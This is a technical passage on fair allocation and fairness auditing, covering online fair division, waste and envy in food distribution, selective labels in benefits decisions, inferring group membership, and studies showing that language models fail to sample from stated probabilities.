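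The survey *Online Fair Division* (2019) concludes that no rule can beat the "blind" random rule by more than logarithmic factors. This is true of guarantees against an opponent who reacts to every allocation, but memory can still help on ordinary sequences. If every item is worth 1 to both charities, strict alternation keeps envy at 1 or less, while the random rule produces average envy of about 80 after 10,000 items. Benade and colleagues also describe a rule for recipients who either want an item or don't. It keeps envy within one item by giving each item to a recipient who has received the fewest so far among those who want it.

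Donors to a food bank don't usually choose their donations to make earlier allocations look unfair. *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy* (Halpern, Psomas and colleagues, 2025) shows how much better an algorithm can do against a weaker opponent. The table gives the worst-case order of the largest envy for a fixed number of recipients, ignoring constants and, in the first row, small differences in the exponent.

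| How the items' values arise | Random recipient | Best algorithm with memory | Best algorithm at 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent reacts to each allocation | √*T* | √*T* | 100 |
| An opponent fixes all the values in advance | √*T* | √(log *T*) | 3 |
| Independent draws from one distribution | √*T* | Constant | Constant |

For independent draws, the algorithm needs the history only near the end. It first gives each item to whoever values it most, which may leave envy of order √*T*. It then reduces that envy by giving roughly the last √*T* × log *T* items to recipients whom the others don't envy. With a million items, this second phase covers between 1 and 2 per cent of them, ignoring constants. Whoever runs the algorithm must still know the totals from the first phase.

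Memory also helps with proportional shares. In *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary*, Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge (2026) consider an opponent who fixes the whole sequence in advance. They measure the fraction of a proportional share that all recipients reach with probability at least 1 − δ, when each recipient's bundle is counted with one extra item that someone else received. With *n* recipients, the random rule guarantees a fraction of order 1/log(*n*/δ). Their algorithm favours recipients who are behind and raises this to order 1/log log(*n*/δ). For 100 recipients and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the fractions are about 1/9 and 1/2, ignoring constants.

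The algorithm must remember how much each recipient valued the items. Cohen and colleagues prove that knowing only who wanted each item isn't enough to improve on the random rule's logarithmic bound. Unlike the random rule, the new algorithm doesn't give every recipient an expected value equal to their proportional share. A food bank may therefore have to choose between giving recipients equal prospects beforehand and better protecting whoever turns out to be unlucky.

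A stricter goal is that no recipient should envy another once one item is removed from the other's goods. For every online algorithm, with or without memory, Cohen and colleagues construct a sequence on which the chance of meeting this goal shrinks exponentially with the number of recipients.

### Envy and waste

Giving everyone nothing also eliminates envy, so fairness between recipients can't be the only measure. In *Sequential Fair Allocation*, Sinclair, Jain and colleagues (2021) study a mobile food pantry that starts with a fixed load and visits *T* places. At each stop, the staff see how many people have come and decide how much to give each of them. They know only the likely numbers at later stops.

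Suppose a van carries 1,000 portions to 100 stops, with an average of 10 people at each and a standard deviation of 3. The total then has a standard deviation of 30. To be fairly sure of not running out, the staff can plan for 1,060 people, two standard deviations above the average, and give each person 0.94 portions. If exactly 1,000 people come, about 57 portions remain. With 100 times as many stops and portions, the same margin of safety leaves about 600 portions, so the waste grows with √*T*, where *T* is the number of stops.

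This plan is a fixed rule, and nobody envies anyone because everyone gets the same amount. Sinclair and colleagues prove that for any policy, apart from constants and logarithms,

waste ≥ min{ √*T*, 1 / envy }.

Memory can therefore reduce the order of the waste only if the pantry allows some envy, with some people getting more than others. Sinclair and colleagues' algorithm, Guarded-Hope, sets a lower and an upper amount per person. At each stop, it gives the upper amount if that would leave enough food to give the lower amount to everyone likely to come later, and otherwise gives the lower amount. Ignoring constants, with 1,000 stops and a permitted difference of 0.1 portions, it wastes about 10 portions, compared with about 32 for the best equal plan.

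When the recipients stay the same, waste instead means giving an item to someone who barely wants it. In *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division*, Zeng and Psomas (2019) look for Pareto efficient allocations, where no other division of the same items would benefit one recipient without harming another. If items come independently from a known distribution, a fixed rule can achieve both Pareto efficiency and vanishing envy. The planner first works out how to divide each type of item to maximize the product of the recipients' values. The rule then assigns each arriving item at random, using the recipients' shares of that type as probabilities.

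Suppose half of the donations are vegetables and half are bread. The kitchen values vegetables at 1 and bread at 0.5, and the shelter values them the other way round. The fixed rule sends all vegetables to the kitchen and all bread to the shelter. After many donations, neither is likely to envy the other, although nobody has kept a count.

If both charities value everything equally, the rule has to assign each item by coin toss, and envy of order √*T* can build up. Zeng and Psomas therefore group recipients with matching tastes and keep a running total of the value each recipient has received. The fixed probabilities decide which group gets an item, and the item goes to the group member with the lowest total. Envy within a group then never exceeds one item, and envy between groups very probably disappears as the number of items grows.

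This result depends on knowing the distribution. Zeng and Psomas prove that if an opponent can fix any sequence in advance, no algorithm with vanishing envy can guarantee more efficiency than the random rule. With two charities, a planner with foresight could almost double what both receive on some sequences. Memory can greatly reduce envy on these sequences, as Halpern and colleagues show, but it can't also guarantee that items go where people value them most.

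### When to keep a count

A count is most valuable when the benefits office has enough flats for all the most urgent families but only some of the next group, because the office then has to adjust how many of that next group it accepts as the queue varies by chance. A count also helps when recipients want the same things, because a fixed rule can only choose between them at random. It matters much less when there are enough urgent families to fill every flat, or when recipients want different things and the office knows what will arrive.

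Keeping a count is also easier with flats than with approval rates, because someone already has to know how many flats are left. The office can add that number to each file, and the number of families still expected.

The number of families still to come is harder to supply. If the office expects 100 families and 120 apply, then by following the budget-ratio rule it will probably have given away every flat by the hundredth family, and the last 20 will get nothing, however great their need. Updating the forecast during the year would reduce this risk.

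## What must be observed to balance error rates

The office can check demographic parity as soon as it decides, using four totals: the applications and approvals in each group. Error rates also depend on who was eligible, and many decision-makers find that out only after saying yes. A lender sees whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a court sees whether a defendant misses a hearing only if it releases them. This problem is usually called selective labels, where a label is the recorded true outcome of a case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the name to a 2017 study of bail decisions by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

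### What approvals alone can show

Suppose the office receives 1,000 applications from each group in a year, refuses 60 per cent of them, and later investigates only the people it pays. The last two columns of the table give the truth about the applicants it refuses, which the office doesn't know.

| | Approved, eligible | Approved, not eligible | Refused, eligible | Refused, not eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
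| Group A | 360 | 40 | 240 | 360 |
| Group B | 300 | 100 | 100 | 500 |

The approval rates are equal, at 40 per cent. The office can also check predictive parity, because it knows that 90 per cent of the people it approved in group A were eligible, compared with 75 per cent in group B. The false negative rates are 40 per cent in group A (240/600) and 25 per cent in group B (100/400), but the office can't calculate them because it doesn't know how many of the 600 people it refused in each group were eligible. Anywhere from none to all of them could have been, so the false negative rate could be anything from 0 to 62.5 per cent (600/960) in group A and from 0 to 66.7 per cent (600/900) in group B. The false positive rates are just as uncertain, because their denominators include the ineligible people the office refused. Without further assumptions, neither a perfect memory of every file and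 decision nor ten times as many applicants would narrow these ranges.

Calculating the rates from approved cases only doesn't work either. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that the gap in true positive rates is then always zero, because the office approved every eligible person in that sample and the rate is 100 per cent in both groups.

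Appeals reveal some wrongful refusals, but not a random sample of them. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 240 people in group A and 100 in group B. If a quarter of those in group A and 60 per cent of those in group B appeal successfully, the office sees 60 successful appeals from each group.

The office could also use a model to predict who was eligible among the people it refused. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how errors in these predictions distort the result:

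measured true positive rate = actual rate × (1 − *r* × *e* / *s*),

where *r* is the share of the group that the office refuses, *e* is the average of predicted minus actual eligibility among those refused, and *s* is the share of the whole group that counts as eligible once the predictions are included. In group A, the actual rate is 60 per cent. If the predictor finds only 120 eligible people among the refusals instead of 240, then *e* = −0.2 and *s* = 0.48, and the measured rate is 75 per cent. That is exactly group B's actual rate, so the 15-point gap disappears from the office's figures. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a program trained to reduce the measured gap may exploit such errors. The office's own language model would be an especially poor choice of predictor, since it has already judged these applicants ineligible once and would probably repeat its mistakes.

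Outside information about the groups can help more. If a reliable survey of applicants shows that 60 per cent of group A is eligible, the office can subtract the 360 eligible people it approved from the 600 who are eligible, which leaves 240 it didn't approve. The office could also use the survey to rule out error-rate balance more directly, with the earlier formula, also used in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), that links the gap in approval rates to the gap in eligibility. Here eligibility differs by 20 points and approval rates don't differ at all, so balance would require the true positive rate to equal the false positive rate. Approved people would then be no more likely to be eligible than their group as a whole, but in group A 90 per cent of approved people were eligible, against 60 per cent of the whole group.

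### Approving some refusals at random

If the office has no such survey, it can approve a small random share of the people its model refuses and investigate them too. A 10 per cent share is 60 people from each group. On average, 24 of them are eligible in group A and 10 in group B. Each sampled person represents ten people the model refused, so the office estimates that the model wrongly refused 240 people in group A and 100 in group B, which gives the correct false negative rates.

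The random approvals lead to 36 wrongful payments in group A and 50 in group B, which at £1,000 each cost £86,000 a year. They also help 34 eligible families the model would have denied. But they change the rates they are used to measure. The overall approval rate rises from 40 to 46 per cent, and each group's false negative rate falls by a tenth.

With 60 people from each group, the standard deviation of the estimated gap is about 6.3 points, so the office could probably tell that a 15-point gap exists but not whether a gap is below five points. To estimate the gap to within five points with 95 per cent confidence, it would have to sample about 240 of the 600 refusals in each group. An office ten times as large would need about 380 of 6,000. The required sample grows much more slowly than the office, so large offices need far fewer checks per applicant to measure error rates.

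*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives two conditions that make this kind of estimate valid. Among people with the same recorded details, those whose outcomes become known must be as likely to be eligible as the rest. Every kind of case must also have some chance of its outcome becoming known.

Human decisions often fail the requirement about recorded details. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of judges, who probably act on information that the data doesn't contain. A stateless model has an advantage because its decision depends only on the file and chance. If the office keeps the complete file and its staff don't override the model, any difference between decisions on identical files is due to chance. If a rule always refuses certain files,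 the office never sees the outcomes for them, but approving some of them at random solves this.

The chance of a random approval can vary between applicants. The office could approve one in five borderline refusals and one in fifty clear ones, then count each approved borderline case five times and each approved clear case fifty times. This would save money on clear cases, but a single surprising result among them would move the estimate a lot.

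Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that exist only after an approval. Whether a family met the conditions for a housing benefit doesn't depend on approval, so a benefits office could investigate a random sample of refused applicants without paying them, provided they cooperate. A bank can't do the same, because applicants can repay a loan only if they receive it.

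*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how to get further evidence from differences in leniency between decision-makers. If cases reach them more or less at random, the lenient ones reveal outcomes for people whom the strict ones would have refused. The office could imitate this by randomly assigning files to a strict or a lenient threshold, although it would still learn nothing about outcomes for people below both. Some earlier researchers filled that gap by assuming that a person whom everyone rejects would have had a bad outcome. That assumption would be unsafe with many copies of one model, because they may all make the same mistake.

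### Learning a balanced rule from approvals

A random sample measures the error rates of an existing rule. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) studies how to find a good rule when outcomes are observed only for approved applicants. Applicants come from a fixed but unknown population. In every round, including the first, the rule in use must have nearly equal expected false positive rates across groups. The same analysis works for false negative rates.

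Their algorithm starts by approving everyone for about √*T* cases. Approving everyone reveals every outcome and keeps the error rates balanced, since both groups have a false positive rate of 100 per cent. The algorithm then considers only coin-toss mixtures of two classifiers that looked balanced on the opening cases, and learns which are most accurate. Its regret is of order √*T*, and the gap between the groups' false positive rates may exceed the chosen limit by order *T*^(−1/4).

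| Cases | Opening approvals | Extra gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |

These figures ignore constants and logarithms. A longer opening phase reduces the extra gap but increases regret. If the gap shrinks like *T*^(−α), regret grows like *T*^(2α), for α between ¼ and ½. With α = ⅓ and a million cases, the extra gap is about one point, and the opening phase takes about 10,000 cases.

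Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off. They construct two nearly identical populations and two accurate classifiers, each balanced on only one of the populations. If the permitted gap is γ, a decider needs about 1/γ² cases to tell the populations apart, or 400 for a gap of five percentage points. Until it has seen that many, it must approve everyone or refuse everyone much of the time, and both policies are inaccurate.

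The benefits office might not be able to afford 400 approvals in a row. It could instead give every applicant a 40 per cent chance of approval, regardless of their file. This also balances the error rates perfectly, and the office would see 400 outcomes after about 1,000 applications.

### When combining balanced predictors loses the balance

All of this assumes a fixed population. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, drop that assumption but let the decider see every outcome, even after a refusal. The decider has several predictors, each with the same error rates in both groups, and must do almost as well as the best one in hindsight. With a fixed population, the decider could do this easily by finding the best predictor and sticking with it.

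Suppose 800 people apply in a year, half from each group, and half of each group is eligible. Only the order in which they apply is unusual. One predictor refuses everyone. The other is wrong in slightly more than a quarter of cases, whatever the applicant's group or true outcome.

| | Eligible in A | Eligible in B | Better predictor | Eligible people refused in A | Eligible people refused in B |
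|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the year | 100 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Refuse everyone | 100 | 0 |
| Second half | 100 of 200 | 200 of 200 | The other one | 25 | 50 |

In the first half, refusing everyone produces mistakes in a quarter of cases, so a decider with low regret does that most of the time. It can't safely use the other predictor, because refusing everyone might be best for the whole year. In the second half, it has to switch to the other predictor. Over the year it refuses 125 of the 200 eligible people in group A (62.5 per cent), but only 50 of the 200 in group B (25 per cent). Each predictor was balanced on its own, yet the combination has a gap of 37.5 percentage points, because more of group A's eligible people applied in the first half, when the decider had good reason to refuse everyone.

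The decider in this example ignores group membership. Blum and colleagues show that considering group membership doesn't solve the problem if one group is smaller and an opponent can react to the decider. The opponent sends eligible people from the smaller group only when the decider is almost certain to refuse them. If that group makes up a quarter of applicants, the opponent can force a gap of about 32 points on any decider with low regret.

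A different measure, equalized error rates, avoids this result. It requires the same share of wrong decisions in each group, counting wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals together. Blum and colleagues achieve it by running a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group. This standard learning method lowers a predictor's weight after each mistake and chooses predictors with probabilities proportional to their weights. In the long run, each copy does about as well as the best predictor for its group, but no better. Since every predictor is equally accurate in both groups, the two copies end up with about the same error rate. Chzhen and colleagues describe a more general goal, equal average payoffs, which becomes demographic parity if the payoff is the decision itself.

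A method that quickly switches to whichever predictor is doing better can still fail to balance error rates. Suppose each of two predictors is right half the time in both groups. In group B, one is right throughout the first half of the cases and the other throughout the second half, so the method makes almost no mistakes. In group A, the better predictor keeps changing unpredictably, so the method is still wrong at least half the time.

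Equal error rates are also a weak standard of fairness. Blum and colleagues describe a college that admits everyone from one ethnic group and nobody from another. If half of each group is qualified, both groups have an error rate of 50 per cent. In the benefits office, a wrongful payment in one group would count the same as an eligible family going without help in the other.

### Late and noisy outcomes

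Even if the office eventually learns the outcome of every case, the information may arrive too late to prevent harm. Suppose investigations take six months, and a new prompt raises group B's false negative rate by 15 points. By the time the first results arrive, about 200 eligible people from group B have applied, and the office has wrongly refused about 30 more of them than it would have under the old prompt. Any correction will also take six months to show up in the figures. If a program keeps strengthening the correction because the figures haven't improved, it will overcorrect. It should adjust slowly, or allow for corrections whose effects haven't shown up yet.

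Early results can also be misleading. Missed loan payments appear within months, but full repayment takes years, so a lender that counts only settled cases will overestimate the share of loans that default. If one group tends to take longer loans, the comparison between groups will be wrong too.

Noise is easier to handle if the errors average out to zero, as they do with the random approvals described above. With a sampling share of 10 per cent, the program can track how many eligible people it refuses in group A by adding ten whenever the applicant in a sampled refusal turns out to be eligible. The count is right on average, but the error for each applicant has a standard deviation σ of about 1.5. With a share of 1 per cent, σ is about 4.9.

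*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* works out what such noise costs. If the noise is Gaussian (following a bell curve) with a fixed σ, any algorithm that guarantees regret of order √*T* must, in the worst case, allow an expected violation of at least order σ√(*T* log *T*). More exactly, if *R* is the guaranteed limit on expected regret and is below *T*/4, then

worst-case expected violation ≥ (σ/2) × √[ *T* × log( *T* / 4*R* ) ].

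For 10,000 cases, σ = 1.5 and *R* = 100, the bound is about 135, or 1.3 per cent of cases. It holds even if only the final total counts and the learner knows exactly how its choices affect the constraint.

The proof compares two constraints that differ by a small constant. Under one, the decider may use any amount; under the other, any use slightly exceeds the limit. After *T* noisy readings, the decider still can't reliably tell which constraint applies. If it holds back, it may lose a lot of reward unnecessarily, and if it doesn't, the small excesses may add up.

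An algorithm in the same paper achieves regret of order √*T* and violation of order √(*T* log *T*), so noise adds little more than a logarithmic factor. The errors need not be Gaussian, but they must average zero and have limited variance. Each reading must also arrive straight after the decision, and some fixed choice must satisfy the constraint in every round. More data won't correct a systematic error, such as the one that arises when investigators often misjudge self-employed applicants and one group has more of them.

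The program must also let positive and negative readings cancel. If the true violation is zero and the program adds up only the positive readings, it will record a false violation of about 0.4σ per case. The paper shows that noise is far more damaging when the rule applies to each case separately. If the noise distribution isn't fixed, no algorithm can keep both regret and the sum of the individual excesses growing more slowly than *T*.

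### When group membership is a guess

An office may know every decision and outcome but not who belongs to which group. American lenders, for example, are not allowed to collect race and ethnicity for most loans other than mortgages. Analysts often estimate them from surnames and addresses, using census data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates in an analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

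Suppose the benefits office receives 100 applications from each of two districts. It approves 60 in the north and 40 in the south, and the census suggests that 80 per cent of northern applicants and 20 per cent of southern ones belong to group A. In the north, group A received between 40 and 60 of the approvals, because only 20 applicants there belong to group B. In the south, group A received between 0 and 20. Overall, the office approved between 40 and 80 of the 100 people in group A, and the other approvals went to group B. Group A's approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 20 percentage points below group B's to 60 points above it.

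| Group A's share in the north and south | Possible gap in approval rates (A minus B) |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | −20 to 60 points |
| 95% and 5% | 10 to 30 points |
| 98% and 2% | 16 to 24 points |

If an analyst assumes that both groups have the same approval rate within each district, the 80 and 20 per cent shares give a single answer of 12 points. The data can't confirm that assumption. It would be especially doubtful if the office used its language model to guess each applicant's group, because the same features of their writing might influence both the guess and the decision.

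Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap in approval rates is uncertain in this way unless the clues perfectly predict either the group or the decision. They derive the narrowest possible ranges for gaps in approval rates and in true positive and true negative rates. More data of the same kind makes the estimates of the endpoints more precise but doesn't narrow the ranges.

How useful the ranges are depends on the clues. In a sample of about 15,000 American mortgage applications, county and income left wide ranges that all included zero. In a test on 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data gave much better clues and showed that a dosing algorithm was less likely to detect a need for a high dose in Asian patients than in the others. But even genetic and medication data together didn't show whether black or white patients had the higher true positive rate.

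The benefits office could avoid most of this uncertainty by asking a random sample of applicants which group they belong to, on a form that isn't given to the model. Unlike census data, the sample would link groups directly to decisions, though refusals to answer could distort it.

### Observations required for each goal

The table lists what the office must find out to check each goal. Where a random sample is enough, the office gets only an estimate. To know the realised error rates exactly, it must learn the true outcome of every case.

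| Goal | Whose group must the office know? | Whose true outcome must it know? | Can it check the goal if only approvals reveal outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the overall approval rate | Nobody's | Nobody's | Yes |
| Demographic parity | All applicants, or a random sample | Nobody's | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Approved applicants | Approved applicants | Yes |
| Cap on the number of eligible people refused | Nobody's | A random sample of refused applicants | No |
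| Equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates, or both | Everyone whose outcome it uses | Approved applicants and a random sample of refused ones | No |
| Equalized error rates | Everyone whose outcome it uses | Approved applicants and a random sample of refused ones | No |

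## Whether language models can follow a stated probability

Some of the fixed rules that balance approval rates or error rates require random decisions on borderline files. So far, a small program outside the language model has made the random draws. The benefits office might instead write the probability into the prompt, for example "approve files like this one with probability 0.7", and rely on the model to follow it in each separate call.

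A stateless model could in principle follow a stated probability, because the software running a language model already draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities that the model computes. To approve with probability 0.7, the model would only have to give "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3. Each call would then be an independent draw with those probabilities.

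### One answer per call

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked language models to give a "1" with probability *p* and a "0" otherwise, using 100 separate calls for each value of *p*. When asked for a "1" 45 per cent of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one in 2 per cent of calls. At 49 per cent it still almost always answered "0", and just above 50 per cent it switched to "1". All eight models tested showed the same switch, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

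A step like this would undo the earlier parity rule, which gives people in group B who score 0.3 a two-thirds chance of approval. The model would approve all of them, raising group B's approval rate from 60 to 70 per cent and opening a ten-point gap between the groups.

When the prompt gives each of two words a probability of exactly 50 per cent, the model's choice can depend on the words themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" in 98 per cent of calls, averaged over both orders. An office that asked for a fair coin toss between a strict and a lenient threshold could therefore get the same threshold nearly every time, depending on what it called them. When the prompt instead gave the first word a probability of 49 per cent, the model chose the other word every time, for all 11 pairs tested.

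The models failed to follow the right probability even when they had worked it out themselves. In one task, they had to assign an ambiguous fragment of genetic sequence to gene A or gene B, given 1,000 clear matches to A and 1,500 to B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 all concluded that they should answer "A" 40 per cent of the time, but they almost never answered "A".

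Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, ran a larger test with 15 probability distributions, from a biased coin to bell curves and distributions with many extreme values. They made 1,000 separate calls per distribution to each of 11 models: GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. A model passed if a standard statistical test found no significant difference between its answers and the target distribution at the 1 per cent level. Llama 4 Scout passed one test, for a coin with a 70 per cent chance of a "1", and the other ten models passed none. To pass the coin test with 1,000 calls, a model had to answer "1" at a rate within about 3.7 percentage points of the target. Seven of the other models missed by about 30 points, as they would if they always answered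 "1".

Llama 4 Scout's success did not carry over to a more realistic task. Zhao and colleagues asked six of the models to write descriptions of a person in a coat for an image generator, again in 1,000 separate calls. The prompt gave US census percentages for gender and ethnicity and asked for seven coat colours in equal shares.

| | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-OSS-120B |
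|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 49.5% | 75.0% | 60.4% | 29.3% | 31.7% | 2.8% | 21.3% |
| White | 57.5% | 41.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 70.5% | 51.3% | 45.0% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 27.1% | 6.5% | 42.9% | 10.3% |
| Black | 12.6% | 24.7% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 15.6% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 33.5% | 28.5% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 4.7% | 29.1% |
| Most common coat colour | 14.3% | 54% | 28% | 39% | 96% | 55% | 54% |

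Llama 4 Scout described women in 97 per cent of its prompts. GPT-4o should have produced about 200 Hispanic people and produced none. The six models err in different directions, so no single change to the prompt would suit them all. An office that tested its model on ones and zeros would learn little about how the model handles a probability included in a housing application.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer "A" 70 per cent of the time and "B" 30 per cent. It answered "A" in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered "B" in all 200. The percentages therefore affected the output only by determining which single answer the model gave.

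Another of their prompts asked for 1 and 5 half the time each, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered "1" in every call. It followed the ban on 2, 3 and 4, which applies to each answer separately, like the office's rule about proof of identity. But the instruction to split the answers evenly, which applies only to the answers taken together, had no effect.

They repeated their tests on five newer models. The table gives the share of 200 calls that produced each model's most common answer.

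| Model | "A" 70%, "B" 30% | Even choice from 1 to 5 | Even choice from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 94% | 78% (42) |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 11% (73) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% (47) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 94% | 89% (53) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 61% | 91% (42) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 86% | 33% (1) |

GPT-5.4 came closest. In a separate run, however, its total variation distance from the 70/30 target was 0.13, which for a choice between two answers means its rate was off by 13 percentage points. A perfect sampler's rate would typically be off by about three points after 200 calls.

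Predictable answers are especially harmful when someone can exploit them. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who has watched the inspections will target the server that the model inspects least. If a model inspected all four equally often, the attacker would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls, the attacker would have succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 per cent of the time against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

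None of these tests covers a model released in late 2026, and newer models may do better. The benefits office can easily check its own model by sending one borderline file 200 times and counting the approvals, but it would need to repeat the check with several files and probabilities.

### Several answers in one reply

A model that gives several answers in one reply can partly correct for the earlier ones, because they are part of the text it uses to produce the next. Yang and Zhang asked for two independent answers per call. At a target of 49 per cent, the first was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". Just above 50 per cent, the pattern reversed. Because the second answer compensates for the first, the pair's average is close to the target, but the answers are not independent.

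With ten answers per reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average came close to the target across the whole range of probabilities. But the results were more regular than independent random answers would be. If each of ten answers independently has a 15 per cent chance of being "1", exactly one "1" should appear in about 35 per cent of replies, none in 20 per cent and three or more in 18 per cent. Most of the models gave exactly one far more often than that, while Qwen 3 gave none in 98.8 per cent of replies.

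Such regularity could help the office. Deciding ten borderline files in one reply would work somewhat like a block in a clinical trial, keeping the number of approvals closer to the target than independent coin tosses would. But the first file would nearly always get the same answer, so the office would have to shuffle the files. It would also have to check that the correction still happens when the model judges real files instead of just producing digits.

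Longer lists are less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues asked for 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median model passed one of the 15 tests, and GPT-4o, the best, passed six. Gu and colleagues found that some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists repeated themselves every ten numbers. When they instead made separate calls that each included all the earlier answers, the model chose digits reasonably evenly, although it tended to avoid the digit it had just given. Strong biases remained when each call included only the last answer.

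Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of 20 answers. Across five targets, the average distance from the target was 0.03 for the lists, compared with 0.52 for single answers. But the 20 answers came in almost the same order in every list, so an office that always used the seventh answer would keep getting the same result. The office could have a program pick a position at random, but that program could also make the original random choice directly.

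GPT-4o was just as accurate when Jang and colleagues asked it to write down the probabilities instead of giving an answer. This is an easy test if the prompt already contains the target, since the model only has to repeat it. Their test on opinion surveys is more informative because the prompt did not give the percentages. GPT-4o estimated how Americans had answered 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, and the average distance between its estimates and the real results was 0.22. The average distance was 0.46 with a common alternative method, in which the model plays 100 different respondents in separate calls and the answers are counted. When the researchers asked the same imaginary respondent the same question 50 times, the answer never changed in 57 per cent of cases.

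Smaller models may not describe a distribution accurately. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could usually name the type of distribution and its parameters. But the probabilities it wrote out for individual outcomes were typically at a distance of 0.71 from the correct ones.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

Raising the temperature makes a model's choice of tokens more random, so it might seem an obvious remedy. To see why it fails, let *z*(A) and *z*(B) be the scores that the model computes for two possible answers. At temperature *T*, the software draws them in the ratio

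P(A) / P(B) = exp( [ *z*(A) − *z*(B) ] / *T* ).

At the usual temperature of 1, a 70/30 split requires the two answers' log-probabilities to differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured a difference of 14.75 in GPT-4o, which would therefore answer "B" about once in 2.5 million calls. At a temperature of 2, the highest the service allows, the rate rises to about once in 1,600. Raising it to 30 per cent would require a temperature of about 17. The difference was only 6.5 without any instruction about percentages, so asking for a 70/30 split made the answers less varied.

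A temperature of 17 wouldn't work for other targets either. For the even split between 1 and 5, the two scores differed by 9.2, and no finite temperature gives options with unequal scores equal chances. Sometimes the option that should be less likely has the higher score. Arabi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to toss a coin with a 0.5 per cent chance of heads, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8 per cent. A higher temperature moves that towards 50 per cent and a lower one towards 100, so no temperature brings it close to 0.5 per cent.

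In these cases the probabilities are already wrong before the software draws an outcome. Arabi and colleagues calculated the small model's output probabilities exactly for 27 targets with at most 12 outcomes, and the median distance from the target was 0.37. Even using the right answer to choose the best temperature for each target removed only 19 per cent of the error on types of distribution that the researchers had set aside for testing.

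A model that reasons before it answers may settle on an answer while reasoning, and the temperature affects every step of that reasoning as well as the final choice. Yang and Zhang saw essentially no change in Gemini 2.5 Pro at its maximum temperature of 2. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 on Qwen3 models, which still failed and increasingly broke the required answer format.

### How training makes the error grow

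Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, which produces a base model. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. The developers of OLMo-2 have released a version from each stage. Jang and colleagues measured how far each version's outputs were, on average, from five target distributions, including a fair coin and a 70/30 split.

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance from the targets |
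|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

The distance also rose between the base model and the finished one in three other families, from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B. Extra training alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the same base model as Qwen2.5 7B and was then trained on a huge amount of further text, had a distance of 0.17.

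The comparison has a weakness, because the base models received three worked examples in their prompts and the finished models received none. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with the same prompt throughout. They added different proportions of the weight change from instruction training to the base model. In Qwen2.5 7B, the distance rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125 per cent. This is good evidence that instruction training increases the error, although base models also miss many targets and the experiment doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

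A model can match one target probability by accident. The finished Llama 3.1 8B was within two points of the 70/30 split but 41 points off on a fair coin, so a test of the 70/30 split alone would have made it look successful.

Jang and colleagues point to rewards for single answers as a likely reason. Suppose a grader gives answer A a score of *r*(A) and answer B a score of *r*(B), and the model gives A with probability *p*. The expected score is

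*p* × *r*(A) + (1 − *p*) × *r*(B).

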